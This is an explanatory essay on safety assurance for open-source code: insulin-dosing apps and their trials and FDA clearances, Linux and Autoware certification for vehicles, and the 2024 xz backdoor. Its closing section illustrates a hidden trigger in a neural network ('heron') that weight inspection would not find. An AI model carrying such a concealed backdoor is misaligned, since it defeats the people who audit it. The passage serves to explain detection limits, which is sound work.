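The first large randomised test was CREATE, a 24-week trial at four sites in New Zealand, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 97 patients, 48 aged 7 to 15 and 49 aged 16 to 70, to automated dosing or a comparison group. The automated group used a modified AndroidAPS with a standard OpenAPS algorithm, a pre-production pump and a commercial glucose sensor. The comparison group also had a pump and a glucose sensor, but no software adjusted their insulin automatically. The main measure was how long patients' glucose stayed in the target range during the last two weeks.

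| | Automated dosing | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 53 |
| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range in the final two weeks | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis | None | None |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range each day. About three points of the gap came from a decline in the comparison group, but the automated group's gain alone is large enough to matter to patients. The trial found no sign that the benefit differed between children and adults. Two people in the automated group withdrew because of connection problems.

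The trial recorded no severe harm, but it was too small to show that such harm is rare. Forty-four people followed for 24 weeks give about 20 person-years of use. Dividing three by that figure, a common statistical rule, gives the highest rate that zero events can't rule out, about 15 severe episodes per 100 people a year. Participants also knew which treatment they were getting, and Lewis, the founder of OpenAPS, was one of the investigators. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, a public body, supported the trial.

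CREATE did not compare open-source software with commercial automated systems. In a non-randomised study summarised in *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*, 30 users of home-built systems spent 78.5 per cent of their time in range, against 68.2 per cent for 38 users of the Medtronic 670G, an early commercial system. People who build their own system probably differ in other ways from people who use a commercial one. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a second randomised trial of AndroidAPS, which had only 20 participants and four weeks of treatment. Its glucose results were similar to those of commercial systems, and it raised no safety concerns. De Bock was a CREATE investigator.

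A result for AndroidAPS also doesn't automatically apply to Loop. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* describes a test in which neither program received information about meals. The pigs' glucose was in range 58 per cent of the time on AndroidAPS and 35 per cent on Loop. People normally tell Loop what they eat, so the figures don't predict how patients would fare, but they show how much the choice of algorithm can matter.

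### The 2019 warning

Three years before the CREATE results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients and clinicians against diabetes devices that it had not authorised for sale, including automated dosing systems (FDA, 2019). In the press release accompanying the 17 May warning, FDA described a serious incident in which a patient combined an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorised dosing system, received an insulin overdose and needed medical attention.

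Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reports that the patient's sensor was authorised, but a separate, unauthorised device used its own algorithm to convert the sensor's electronic signal into glucose values. If such a device reads too high, dosing software that works as intended will still give too much insulin.

The warning and the trial are compatible. FDA worried about combinations of parts that nobody had tested together, while the CREATE investigators chose one combination and gave it to every participant in the automated group. One report can't establish how often overdoses happen, because nobody was counting the users and nobody was obliged to collect their complaints. FDA also acknowledged that some patients chose these systems because of cost or personal preference. It accused companies of illegal marketing but only advised patients to talk to a doctor and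 use authorised devices.

### What Tidepool had to add

Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software, set out to turn Loop into an authorised product. Its founder, Howard Look, has a daughter with type 1 diabetes who used the original app. In 2018 Tidepool hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, and two charities contributed $6 million. Tidepool submitted its version to the FDA in December 2020 and received clearance 767 days later, on 23 January 2023. Tidepool used the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its version with Control-IQ, a commercial dosing system from Tandem Diabetes Care.

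The community had supplied the basic code and a large group of experienced users, and Tidepool had to add evidence and an organisation. FDA's decision summary describes a hazard analysis that traced each identified risk to a control in the design, much as a safety case would. Tidepool ran more than 2,900 automated test cases on each build, and fifty-one people tried the app in a simulated setting to show that they could use it safely. Tidepool also had to train patients and doctors, and to record every dosing command and alarm so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

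FDA also required a plan specifying which company would investigate and report a complaint when the app, sensor and pump came from different makers. This addressed the problem of many hands. The clearance letter names Tidepool and requires it to follow federal rules on quality control, correcting defects and reporting injuries.

Those duties require a quality system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, releasing and correcting a product. Tidepool has published a map of its quality system under a Creative Commons licence. *IMDRF SaMD N23, ISO 13485, US FDA QMS Map* (Data and Ramerman, 2025) lists separate procedures for handling complaints, sharing them with partner companies, reporting serious events and conducting a recall. Any volunteer project may copy the document, but it would still need people whose job is to answer complaints.

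Users gave up a good deal of flexibility in exchange. Tidepool Loop requires a prescription and works only with pumps and sensors that Tidepool has validated. Users can set a glucose target only between 87 and 180 mg/dL and a safety limit only between 67 and 110 mg/dL. The app is for people aged six and over who use one of two named insulins. Tidepool can add compatible devices by following a procedure that FDA has already reviewed, but other changes that could significantly affect safety need a new submission. Patients can't edit the cleared app's algorithm and use their version the same day, as they could with the original Loop.

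The evidence behind the clearance came from people using the original app. The study had 606 new and 266 existing users, but the analysis that matched the product's intended use included only 175 people, all at least six years old, who had kept their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90 per cent of the time. Their average time in range rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Severe hypoglycaemia fell from 192 episodes per 100 person-years in the three months before the study to 42 in the six months after it began. Some of that fall may be chance, since people may be more likely to try a new system after a bad few months. Among the 19 participants aged 14 to 17, the rate rose from 42 to 89, but this reflects only five episodes.

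The FDA was not fully satisfied with the study. The participants were mostly white, and were richer and better educated than patients in general. The study was also too small to detect differences in rare harms. The agency cleared the app but said it would order a further study after the product went on sale.

### A cleared app without a pump

When Tidepool's app received clearance, no pump on the market could legally take commands from another company's software. Medtronic and Insulet had both helped with development, but Medtronic had stopped work on a compatible system and Insulet was concentrating on its own system. Tidepool could not sell its app without a pump maker's agreement, which the original Loop's developers had never needed. In June 2026 Tidepool still listed the app as "not currently available for use".

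Patients eventually got the algorithm in a new pump. DEKA Research & Development, an engineering company, rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language to run on its own hardware. To rely on Tidepool's clinical evidence, DEKA had to show that its copy behaved the same way. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA compared the programs' individual units, then ran both programs on 25 sets of fixed inputs and 15 day-long scenarios of meals, exercise and sensor faults. Finally, DEKA gave both about a million random 24-hour sequences, and the results were equivalent in 99.76 per cent of them. The remainder works out to over 2,000 sequences. DEKA reviewed each one and traced the differences to tiny rounding discrepancies that sometimes pushed a value across a threshold.

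Most forks of open-source software never undergo a comparison like this one. The comparison shows that DEKA copied the algorithm faithfully, but not that the algorithm is safe for every patient. When FDA cleared DEKA's version, Tidepool's follow-up study had not begun because Tidepool had not sold anything. The agency judged that the same uncertainty applied to DEKA's version and said it would order a study of it too.

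In March 2024, MedTech Dive reported the clearance of the complete system, twiist. Sequel Med Tech sells it, and Tidepool celebrated its launch in 2025 as proof that a patient-led design had reached the market. By 2026 twiist was also advertised for adults with type 2 diabetes, and on 17 June FDA (2026) issued DEKA another clearance for the system.

The community's algorithm may soon have a competitor on twiist, the pump that carries it. Diabeloop (2026) announced in January that Sequel would add Diabeloop's DBLG2 dosing software to the pump, with a US launch planned for 2027. Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate*, written from within the do-it-yourself community, describes this as Sequel moving beyond Tidepool, while the companies presented it as more choice for patients. Either way, commercial partners now decide which pumps carry the cleared algorithm, without a vote from the volunteers who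 wrote the original.

No recall of twiist appears to have occurred by late 2026, though the pump has been on sale for little more than a year. Established manufacturers have had several recalls. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) records a software defect in Tandem's updated Control-IQ+ that could trigger an unexpected automatic bolus. The recall covered 122,958 pumps. Closed code and regulatory clearance did not prevent the defect, but Tandem had a legal duty to deal with it. FDA can also act when a company neglects its duties. In 2026 it sent Beta Bionics, another pump maker, a warning letter over the company's handling of complaints about severe high and low blood sugar, MedTech Dive reported.

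### When patients build their own

Many patients still use versions that no regulator has cleared. In *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil, who spent an average of 78.5 per cent of their time in the target glucose range. Their equipment included an add-on Bluetooth transmitter for the sensor and a pump with no automation of its own. Even if the software in such a setup is well tested, the Bluetooth link that sends it glucose readings may not be.

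Doctors have had to decide how to care for patients who use these systems. ACP's *Do not use unauthorized devices for diabetes management, FDA warns* (2019) relayed the regulator's warning to American physicians. Under the American Diabetes Association's more practical treatment standards, clinicians can't prescribe these systems but should help people who choose them to stay safe. A doctor can review the basal rates and correction factors that the software uses, examine the glucose record, and make sure the patient has another way to take insulin if the pump or phone fails. Refusing to discuss the system would not stop the patient from using it. Wilkinson and de Bock hope that trials will make clinicians less hesitant.

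The user bears most of the responsibility for the uncleared system. She chose the parts, built the app, accepted a licence without a warranty and has to install the developers' fixes herself. A pump maker can say that it never approved the combination, and the volunteers have no contract with her. European law also treats software shared non-commercially less strictly than products for sale. A doctor still owes her competent care, but no court appears to have settled how far that duty extends to software the doctor did not prescribe.

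An adult who uses Loop to dose her own insulin takes most of the risk herself, while an openpilot user shares it with everyone else on the road. The main exception is children, whose parents have to accept the risk for them. The youngest participant that Lum and colleagues followed was a year old.

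## Linux and Autoware: certifying open-source code for vehicles

Linux already runs the navigation and entertainment screens in many cars, where a software failure rarely endangers anyone. Carmakers now want to use it for driver assistance too, partly because they are replacing dozens of small computers in each vehicle with a few powerful ones. As with Tidepool's insulin-dosing app, somebody has to produce safety evidence for code that other people wrote without it. But the Linux kernel is far larger, at roughly 40 million lines, and most of its developers never had cars in mind.

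### What ISO 26262 requires

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems working correctly. For road vehicles the main standard is ISO 26262, which is voluntary, though carmakers commonly write it into contracts with suppliers. Engineers start by listing what could go wrong and rating each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, 1 to 3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard sets the levels out in a table, and adding up the three ratings gives the same answers:

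severity + exposure + controllability = 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B, 7 for A.

Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. A car that suddenly steers as hard as it can on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so its steering software must meet ASIL D, the most demanding level. If engineers rate failed brake lights at 2, 4 and 2, the total is 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) also uses brake light control as its example of ASIL B.

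For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, such as preventing the car from steering unless a driver or an approved system commands it. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes how they refine these goals into requirements for the whole system, then for its parts, and finally for software and hardware. The safety case must link every goal to evidence such as test results or analyses. An assessor should also be able to trace code back to requirements, and so find functions that no requirement calls for.

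Linux developers produce little of the documentation that the safety standard requires, because a maintainer can accept a change without a written requirement behind it. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, points out that source code specifies what a program does but not what it is supposed to do. If the kernel occasionally wakes a braking program 20 milliseconds late, a tester can't say whether the kernel has failed unless someone has written down a limit. Linux also has nobody with the authority over development that the standard expects. Linus Torvalds can refuse a change, but he can't make thousands of contributors employed by other companies follow a safety plan.

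Manufacturers may use open-source modules under ISO 26262 if the developers followed the necessary safety standards. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), software for automated vehicles often relies on open-source tools and libraries whose developers did not follow those standards.

### Certifying a part before anyone has chosen the car

The supplier of an operating system doesn't know which hazards its product will have to guard against, because the same kernel might control brake lights in one car and play music in another. Suppliers therefore use what ISO 26262 calls a "safety element out of context", a component developed on stated assumptions about its later use. The supplier gives buyers a list of these assumptions, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in its vehicle.

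Suppose a supplier has its operating system certified on the assumption that a separate chip will put the car into a safe state if the system stops responding. A carmaker that leaves out the chip can't rely on the certificate. It would have to analyse how the omission affects safety and probably produce new evidence.

*Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers whether Jailhouse, an open-source program that divides one computer among several operating systems, could qualify as an element of this kind. It could in principle, but no public document described how its developers had planned or designed it, so someone would have had to write that documentation from scratch. Since 2024, suppliers have also had ISO/PAS 8926, which covers existing software whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. A supplier can use it to argue that the software is suitable after adding the missing analysis and tests.

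Some safety engineers dislike the idea of pre-certified components. *Critical systems Linux* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes one who complained that vendors can get a component "pre-certified" without specific safety requirements and then suggest to customers that they need such components to achieve safety. That is a fair criticism of the marketing, but the standard still requires the carmaker to make the safety case for the complete vehicle.

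### What ELISA declines to promise

Companies that want to use Linux in safety-critical systems share some of the work through ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project. Its first members included Arm, Toyota and a BMW subsidiary (Olin, 2019, *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*). Honda and KernelCI, which runs automated tests on new kernels, joined in March 2025 (Meanor, 2025, *Honda and KernelCI join the Enabling Linux in Safety Applications (ELISA) Project*).

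Some of ELISA's working groups study the kernel's architecture, its features, the tools and how developers change it. Others apply the results to aircraft, cars and medical devices. Anyone can attend the public meetings and contribute, whether or not their employer pays for membership.

The ELISA Project does not publish a safe version of Linux. In its FAQ, it warns that its output "cannot engineer your system to be safe" and cannot ensure that users know how to apply its methods. It also rules out creating a separate kernel for safety-critical work or relieving users of their "responsibilities, legal obligations and liabilities". A carmaker can therefore use ELISA's methods and documents for free, but another company or the carmaker's own engineers must take responsibility for a particular system.

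### The version Red Hat certified

Red Hat, which sells supported versions of Linux to businesses, announced plans in 2021 for a certified version for cars, now called Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System. Its assessor is exida, a private company that certifies products against safety standards. exida started with a library of mathematical functions, according to its *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024). Its *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) covers the next step, "mixed criticality", which means running safety-critical and ordinary programs on the same kernel. In May 2025 Red Hat announced certification of the operating system as a safety element out of context, for uses up to ASIL B, and planned a full release for the third quarter of that year.

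To get a stable target, Red Hat chose version 5.14 of the kernel, released in August 2021, and added selected features from later versions. The certified scope covers memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking and some of the software outside the kernel. Red Hat lists one processor, Renesas's R-Car S4, as within the safety scope. Customers must use the packages that Red Hat built and signed, and may not compile the system from source. They can add other software, but only validated packages may run in the safety-critical part.

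Someone also had to supply the missing specification. Jones reports that Red Hat used the Linux "man pages", the reference manual entries for commands and functions. Its engineers extracted requirements from these pages and wrote tests for them. Links from the requirements to the code appeared to be unfinished. Jones made a rough estimate of the work involved, assuming 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional behaviours, each with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use:

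(2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files.

Testing combinations of options would require at least ten times as many tests, though a version of the kernel with fewer functions would need fewer. Such tests can show that the kernel does what its manual describes, but not whether the manual omits something a car needs.

Red Hat gives more detail about how it keeps ordinary programs from disturbing safety-critical ones. The ordinary programs run in a container, which hides from them any files and devices they have no permission to use. As Red Hat describes the tests, engineers looked for three kinds of interference:

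- To look for damage to memory, they sent large numbers of unusual requests to the kernel from the ordinary side, with a tool running that detects illegal memory access.
- To look for delays, they measured how quickly safety-critical programs responded while other software kept the ordinary side busy.
- To look for competition over resources, they loaded the ordinary side again and checked that memory and other resources set aside for safety-critical programs stayed available.

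They also deliberately introduced faults to check that the kernel's protections detected them, and left unnecessary kernel code out of the product. As a last safeguard, Red Hat relies on a separate hardware watchdog, a timer that reacts if the software stops signalling that it is working.

exida's judgement differs from the clearance that FDA gave Tidepool, because exida is a private company and Red Hat calls it a partner. Many of Red Hat's developers also studied for exida's own safety qualification. Such ties are common in certification, and exida is itself accredited, but outsiders can't easily tell how hard it pressed. The public CentOS Automotive SIG's *Introducing Automotive Stream Distribution (AutoSD)* explains that only customers get the product's safety requirements and documents.

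An engineer who described himself as a newcomer to the field commented on Jones's post, calling ASIL B Linux "a joke". He had worked on a certified program of only 10,000 lines and asked how anyone had tested and documented something as large as Linux to a comparable standard. Jones was more hopeful, and expected companies to start with modest functions such as headlights, then compete to do the certification better.

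Buyers should also check what exida has certified. Red Hat's *ISO 26262 ASIL B*, a page on the company's customer site, lists only the mathematical library and mixed criticality, although its 2025 announcement covers the operating system. In May 2026 Red Hat announced that Nissan would use the operating system in its next central vehicle computer. Neither company appears to have named a car on sale that runs it.

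### When the public code moves on

Kernel developers publish a new version every nine or ten weeks, and they stopped maintaining 5.14 in November 2021. A carmaker can't just install the latest kernel, because exida assessed a different one. It can't ignore new fixes either, since attackers can use each published fix to find weaknesses in older copies. Red Hat therefore copies selected changes into its own kernel, traces the differences back to the public version and tests again before each release.

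Red Hat also publishes a preview of the product, called AutoSD, which anyone can download, examine and change. It contains the technology to run safety-critical programs, but CentOS Automotive SIG's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications* warns that AutoSD is not certified. Under the arrangement it describes, Red Hat certifies its product out of context, hardware makers certify their chips, and the carmaker must certify the combination in its vehicle. Responsibility is still divided among several companies, but each knows in advance which part it must answer for.

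The public project does gain from the commercial one. A chip maker that wants Red Hat to certify its hardware normally has to get its drivers accepted into the main Linux kernel first, according to CentOS Automotive SIG's *Understanding hardware enablement for Automotive Stream Distribution (AutoSD)*. Other Linux users then get the drivers too, including fixes for any faults reviewers caught.

Red Hat hopes that automated testing will cut recertification to a fraction of the usual time, but there is little evidence for this so far. In October 2026 Red Hat and the German firm Ferrous Systems announced programming tools for what seems to be version 2 of the operating system. They expect to release the combined product in the second half of 2027, in line with "safety-certified" versions of the system. This suggests that version 2 was still uncertified 17 months after Red Hat announced version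 1's certificate.

### Autoware's bus in Shiojiri

Autoware is open-source self-driving software. It locates the vehicle, detects what is around it, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Shinpei Kato and colleagues released it at Nagoya University in 2015, and Kato founded TIER IV to develop it commercially. The Autoware Foundation, which TIER IV and two other companies set up in 2018, owns the trademark and gives member companies a shared place to work on the code, but it doesn't operate the buses that run on Autoware.

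Future Transport News' *TIER IV's AI Pilot system achieves Level 4 status in Nagano Prefecture* describes AI Pilot, a product TIER IV sells that consists of Autoware, sensors, an on-board computer and a passenger information system. Other firms use Autoware through TIER IV's designs. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a shuttle service using Suzuki's Solio, a small passenger car, started in November 2025.

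An operator in Japan needs two approvals to run a vehicle without a driver. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and its driving system under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, and then the prefecture's public safety commission grants an operating permit under the Road Traffic Act. The first such case was a project in the town of Eiheiji. A national research institute applied for the vehicle approval, which the economy ministry announced in March 2023 (METI, 2023). The operating permit followed in May (METI, 2023).

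In Shiojiri, Nagano Prefecture, the private company TIER IV reports that it received the vehicle certification for its Minibus in October 2024 and the operating permit in January 2025. Both approvals are for Level 4, meaning the system does all the driving under defined conditions. The bus runs between the railway station and city hall at up to 35 kilometres an hour, sharing the road with pedestrians and other traffic.

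TIER IV named AI Pilot, not Autoware, as the certified system. Under the Road Traffic Act, the permit holder must appoint someone to supervise the vehicles, and the commission can suspend or revoke the permit. Police therefore know whom to contact after a crash and can take the bus off the road. They have no comparable power over someone who downloads Autoware and tries it in a private car, though ordinary traffic law still applies to that driver.

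The Minibus is approved for driverless operation, but TIER IV's *Shiojiri, Nagano Prefecture*, a page that mentions the certification, describes the bus as "currently" operating at Level 2, with a human supervising. That may be sensible caution, but it also makes the approvals weaker evidence of driverless safety than they sound.

Several companies share the work in such services. In Komatsu, where TIER IV obtained vehicle certification for another bus, EVMagz reports that Aisan Technology makes the 3D maps and BOLDLY monitors the vehicles remotely. The insurer Sompo Japan assesses the risks. An outdated map or a slow response from the monitoring centre could contribute to a crash even if Autoware worked as designed.

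### Perception without a specification

Engineers can write requirements for most ordinary vehicle code. They might require a braking program to respond to a command within 10 milliseconds, then measure whether it does. It is much harder to specify what a neural network must recognise as a pedestrian. A list would have to include people in wheelchairs, children half hidden by parked cars and someone carrying a mattress in the rain, and it would still be incomplete.

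Autoware includes neural networks that detect objects from laser scans. Since a network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, an assessor can't trace a requirement to recognise cyclists to specific lines of code. A common measure of thorough testing is whether the tests run every line of the program, but this shows little about a network, because the same code runs whether or not it detects the cyclist.

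A perception network can also miss someone when the camera works and the computer performs every calculation correctly. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that such failures fall outside ISO 26262. Engineers instead use ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended function. They look for situations that the system handles badly, including ones nobody had thought of, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. ISO added a document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

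Much of the evidence has to be statistical. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. A bus that passes the same stop every day collects encounters quickly, but they resemble each other too much to count as independent. If developers retrain the network, they have to repeat the tests or show that the old results still apply.

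The low speed and fixed route in Shiojiri make the task easier. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, a bus travelling at 35 kilometres an hour stops in about 16 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour it would need nearly 130 metres, so it would have to recognise a person from much further away. Engineers can also study a fixed route junction by junction, whereas an openpilot user can take comma.ai's software onto almost any road without any authority having approved the route.

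### Shared code and separate assurance

Sharing code can save carmakers money, because they don't each have to write and maintain an operating system. Chip makers, carmakers and universities can also report faults that one supplier might miss. Nissan expects more control over its software. If a vendor stops supporting a system while the cars are still in use, a customer with the source code is better placed than the buyer of a closed system. But vendors make most of the claims about cost, and no independent study appears to have compared the full cost of certified Linux with that of a proprietary system.

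Carmakers have a proprietary alternative in QNX, which has a safety edition certified up to ASIL D. Its kernel is much smaller than Linux's and therefore easier to examine completely. In a mailing-list discussion, a critic doubted that anyone could use statistics to measure confidence in software as complex as an operating system. A developer named Paul, replying in *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, hoped to prove otherwise.

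Community projects have made less progress towards certification than vendors. According to *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, had no public ISO 26262 certificate, and the developers of Zephyr, a small operating system, were still working towards one. Volunteers can write requirements and tests, but someone has to pay an assessor and maintain a particular version for years. A vendor that pays for this has a commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

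Companies that certify open-source code can publish some of their safety evidence. In May 2025, the British company Codethink published exida's assessment of its Linux-based system. exida's *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025) describes a safety argument for uses up to ASIL D and an open framework for maintaining it. The assessment supports Codethink's method, but a carmaker would still have to make the safety case for its own vehicle. Ferrous Systems also publishes the qualification documents for its programming tools, so competitors and critics can check its reasoning.

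Even complete publication would not extend the assurance to every copy of the code. A carmaker that compiled Red Hat's source code itself would have much the same software, but the certification would not cover it. Another company that installed Autoware on an identical minibus in the next town would still need a permit in its own name before running it without a driver.

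## The xz backdoor: what public inspection finds in code and in model weights

A safety certificate covers one build of a program. People who use open-source software without a certificate usually rely on the looser assurance that faults won't last long in code anyone can read. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond put this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named the rule after Linus Torvalds. An attack on the compression software xz in 2024 severely tested this rule.

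xz shrinks files, and many other programs use its library to read and write the compressed format. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using it. Nobody would call xz safety-critical by itself. But in February 2024 one of its two maintainers released a version containing a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider in. On an affected machine the attacker could run any command without logging in, whatever that machine was there to do.

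### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change. Useful changes followed. In spring 2022, two other strangers began complaining on the project's mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists their messages by date. "Jigar Kumar" complained that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes, and said that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over the project.

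By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. Tan was merging changes directly by December, and in March 2023 built a release and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether Tan was one person. Many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign never appeared elsewhere, even in leaked databases, so somebody probably created them for the campaign.

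In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that Tan had worked more on documentation and translations than on the program itself. Only eight commits were malicious, all of them from 2024. Tan, a newcomer, also took over the releases, the support questions and the website, which looks suspicious in hindsight but is also what keen volunteers do. A maintainer who suspected all of them would soon have no help. According to *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, Collin's exhaustion was not the whole explanation, because paid and rested maintainers welcome help too.

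### A package that differed from the source

Tan put the larger part of the backdoor in the public repository, disguised as test files. A compression library needs deliberately damaged files to test itself on, and a reviewer can't read their raw bytes as code. The disguised files did nothing by themselves. The instructions that activated them were in the release package, which Tan built and signed. Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement on the project's website, that those instructions were never in the repository.

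Release packages for this kind of software routinely contain extra files that make installation easier, so one more attracted no attention. Someone who had read every line of the repository would have missed this essential part of the backdoor, because it was only in the release package. Linux distributions such as Debian, which compile and repackage software for their users, worked from that package.

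One malicious change was publicly visible. In late February 2024, Tan silently disabled one of xz's security features by adding a typo to a build check. The record lists Collin as the committer, and he probably overlooked the typo.

The main target was OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't itself use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with the service manager systemd, whose library loaded the xz library. Tan urged distributions to adopt the new version of xz quickly. When Red Hat's testers saw memory errors in early March, Tan published a supposed fix and then a second release with an adjusted backdoor. By coincidence, systemd's developers were already removing the link to xz, which would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted the change.

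### The discovery

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, had no connection with xz. He was measuring very small differences in performance and needed an idle machine, but login processes kept using a surprising amount of processor time, even when login attempts from strangers on the internet failed immediately. He ran a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and traced the usage to the xz library but not to a specific function. He then remembered an odd memory warning from his tests a few weeks earlier.

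Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that logging in took 0.3 seconds before the backdoor and 0.8 seconds after. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he says he used this delay only later, as a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active, although in the popular version of the story it is what he noticed first. A copy built from the public repository behaved normally, so he first blamed Debian. He realised that the fault came from xz itself when he found the added instructions in the project's own package.

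Freund warned the distributions privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and Debian returned to an older version the same day. He published his findings on the 29th. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora and Debian and one continuously updated distribution, openSUSE Tumbleweed. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone exploiting it. Freund wrote on LWN that finding it "Really required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*).

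### What openness contributed

Freund could trace a problem from the login program into a library he had never worked on because he had the source code for both. By the time he published, one developer had isolated the injected code and another had written a script to detect vulnerable machines. Others reconstructed the takeover within days from public emails and commits. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people active in the project after the disclosure, up from 19 during the attack. GitHub blocked access to the repository, which made the analysis harder, but Collin still had the code on his own server.

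Customers of a closed product might also have noticed the extra processor use, but they would have had to ask the vendor to explain it. A vendor does know its employees' names and can pay people to review their work, though neither guarantees safety. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into closed network-management software from SolarWinds, and it went undetected for about nine months.

Nobody had paid a reviewer for xz or checked who Tan was, and nobody outside the project caught the backdoor before release. One LWN reader defended the "many eyes" argument by saying that one person has to spot a problem before many others can make it easy to solve. The xz case supports this narrower claim but counts against the assumption that people will read code because it is public. About ten people were active on xz's chat channel, and they had little reason to study damaged test files or installation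 scripts.

### Funding, identity and release checks since 2024

Collin reviewed almost three years of commits and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. Tan's commits were unsigned, but Collin reports in his review notes on the Tukaani website that he found no sign that anyone had forged their authorship. A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer, and the project is busier than it was before Tan arrived. Collin opened a donations account in January 2025, though Finnish fundraising law prevents him from accepting money from people in Finland. Donations like these may not pay for anyone to check a maintainer's work.

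Most of the concrete changes elsewhere have been technical. Przymus and Durieux list stricter build tools, new software for auditing distribution packages, and projects that are reducing their dependencies. On the day Freund raised the alarm, Arch Linux began building xz straight from the repository, which would have left out Tan's extra instructions. A malicious maintainer could still put the whole backdoor in the repository, but reviewers would then have a chance to see it. Reproducible builds are a more general check, in which independent parties compile the same source and compare the results. This can expose tampering on a build server, but if all the parties had started from Tan's package, they would have reproduced the backdoor.

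*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several parties review each module and that automated systems monitor contributors' behaviour. The paper claims that this design would have stopped the xz attack, but the claim is untested. Several apparently fake people supported Tan, and one of them might have volunteered as a second reviewer.

Another option is to check developers' and suppliers' identities. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government summit on software supply chains in July 2025 stressed the importance of knowing who had developed and supplied both open and closed software. This would deter some attackers, but an intelligence agency can supply a real person with genuine identity documents. Attackers can also steal a trusted identity. In September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug, two widely used JavaScript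 packages, into giving up his login, then published malicious versions from his account. Outsiders noticed within hours, so quick detection worked better than checking who owned the account would have.

There is little evidence that the newer measures prevent attacks, partly because nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden. Attacks may also be getting easier. Tan built a reputation with typo fixes and translations, which language models can now produce in bulk. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting such changes to the tool, so that nobody gains trust by submitting them.

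### Why reading weights is different

Tan's instructions were hard to read, but a programmer could decode them, because every command in a script has a defined effect. The parameters of a neural network are just as visible. A single unit in a simple network might compute

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*).

Suppose that *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 1, *b* is −1.5, and each input *x* is either 0 or 1. The output is then 0.5 when both inputs are 1, and zero otherwise. If a reader knows that *x*₁ means "the message mentions a password" and *x*₂ means "the message contains the word *heron*", she can see that the unit responds only to messages that do both. In a language model, most units take their inputs from thousands of others, and those inputs rarely have such clear meanings. A behaviour she is looking for may also depend on many units at once. Reading seven billion parameters at one a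 second would take her more than 220 years, and she still wouldn't know how the model responds to *heron*.

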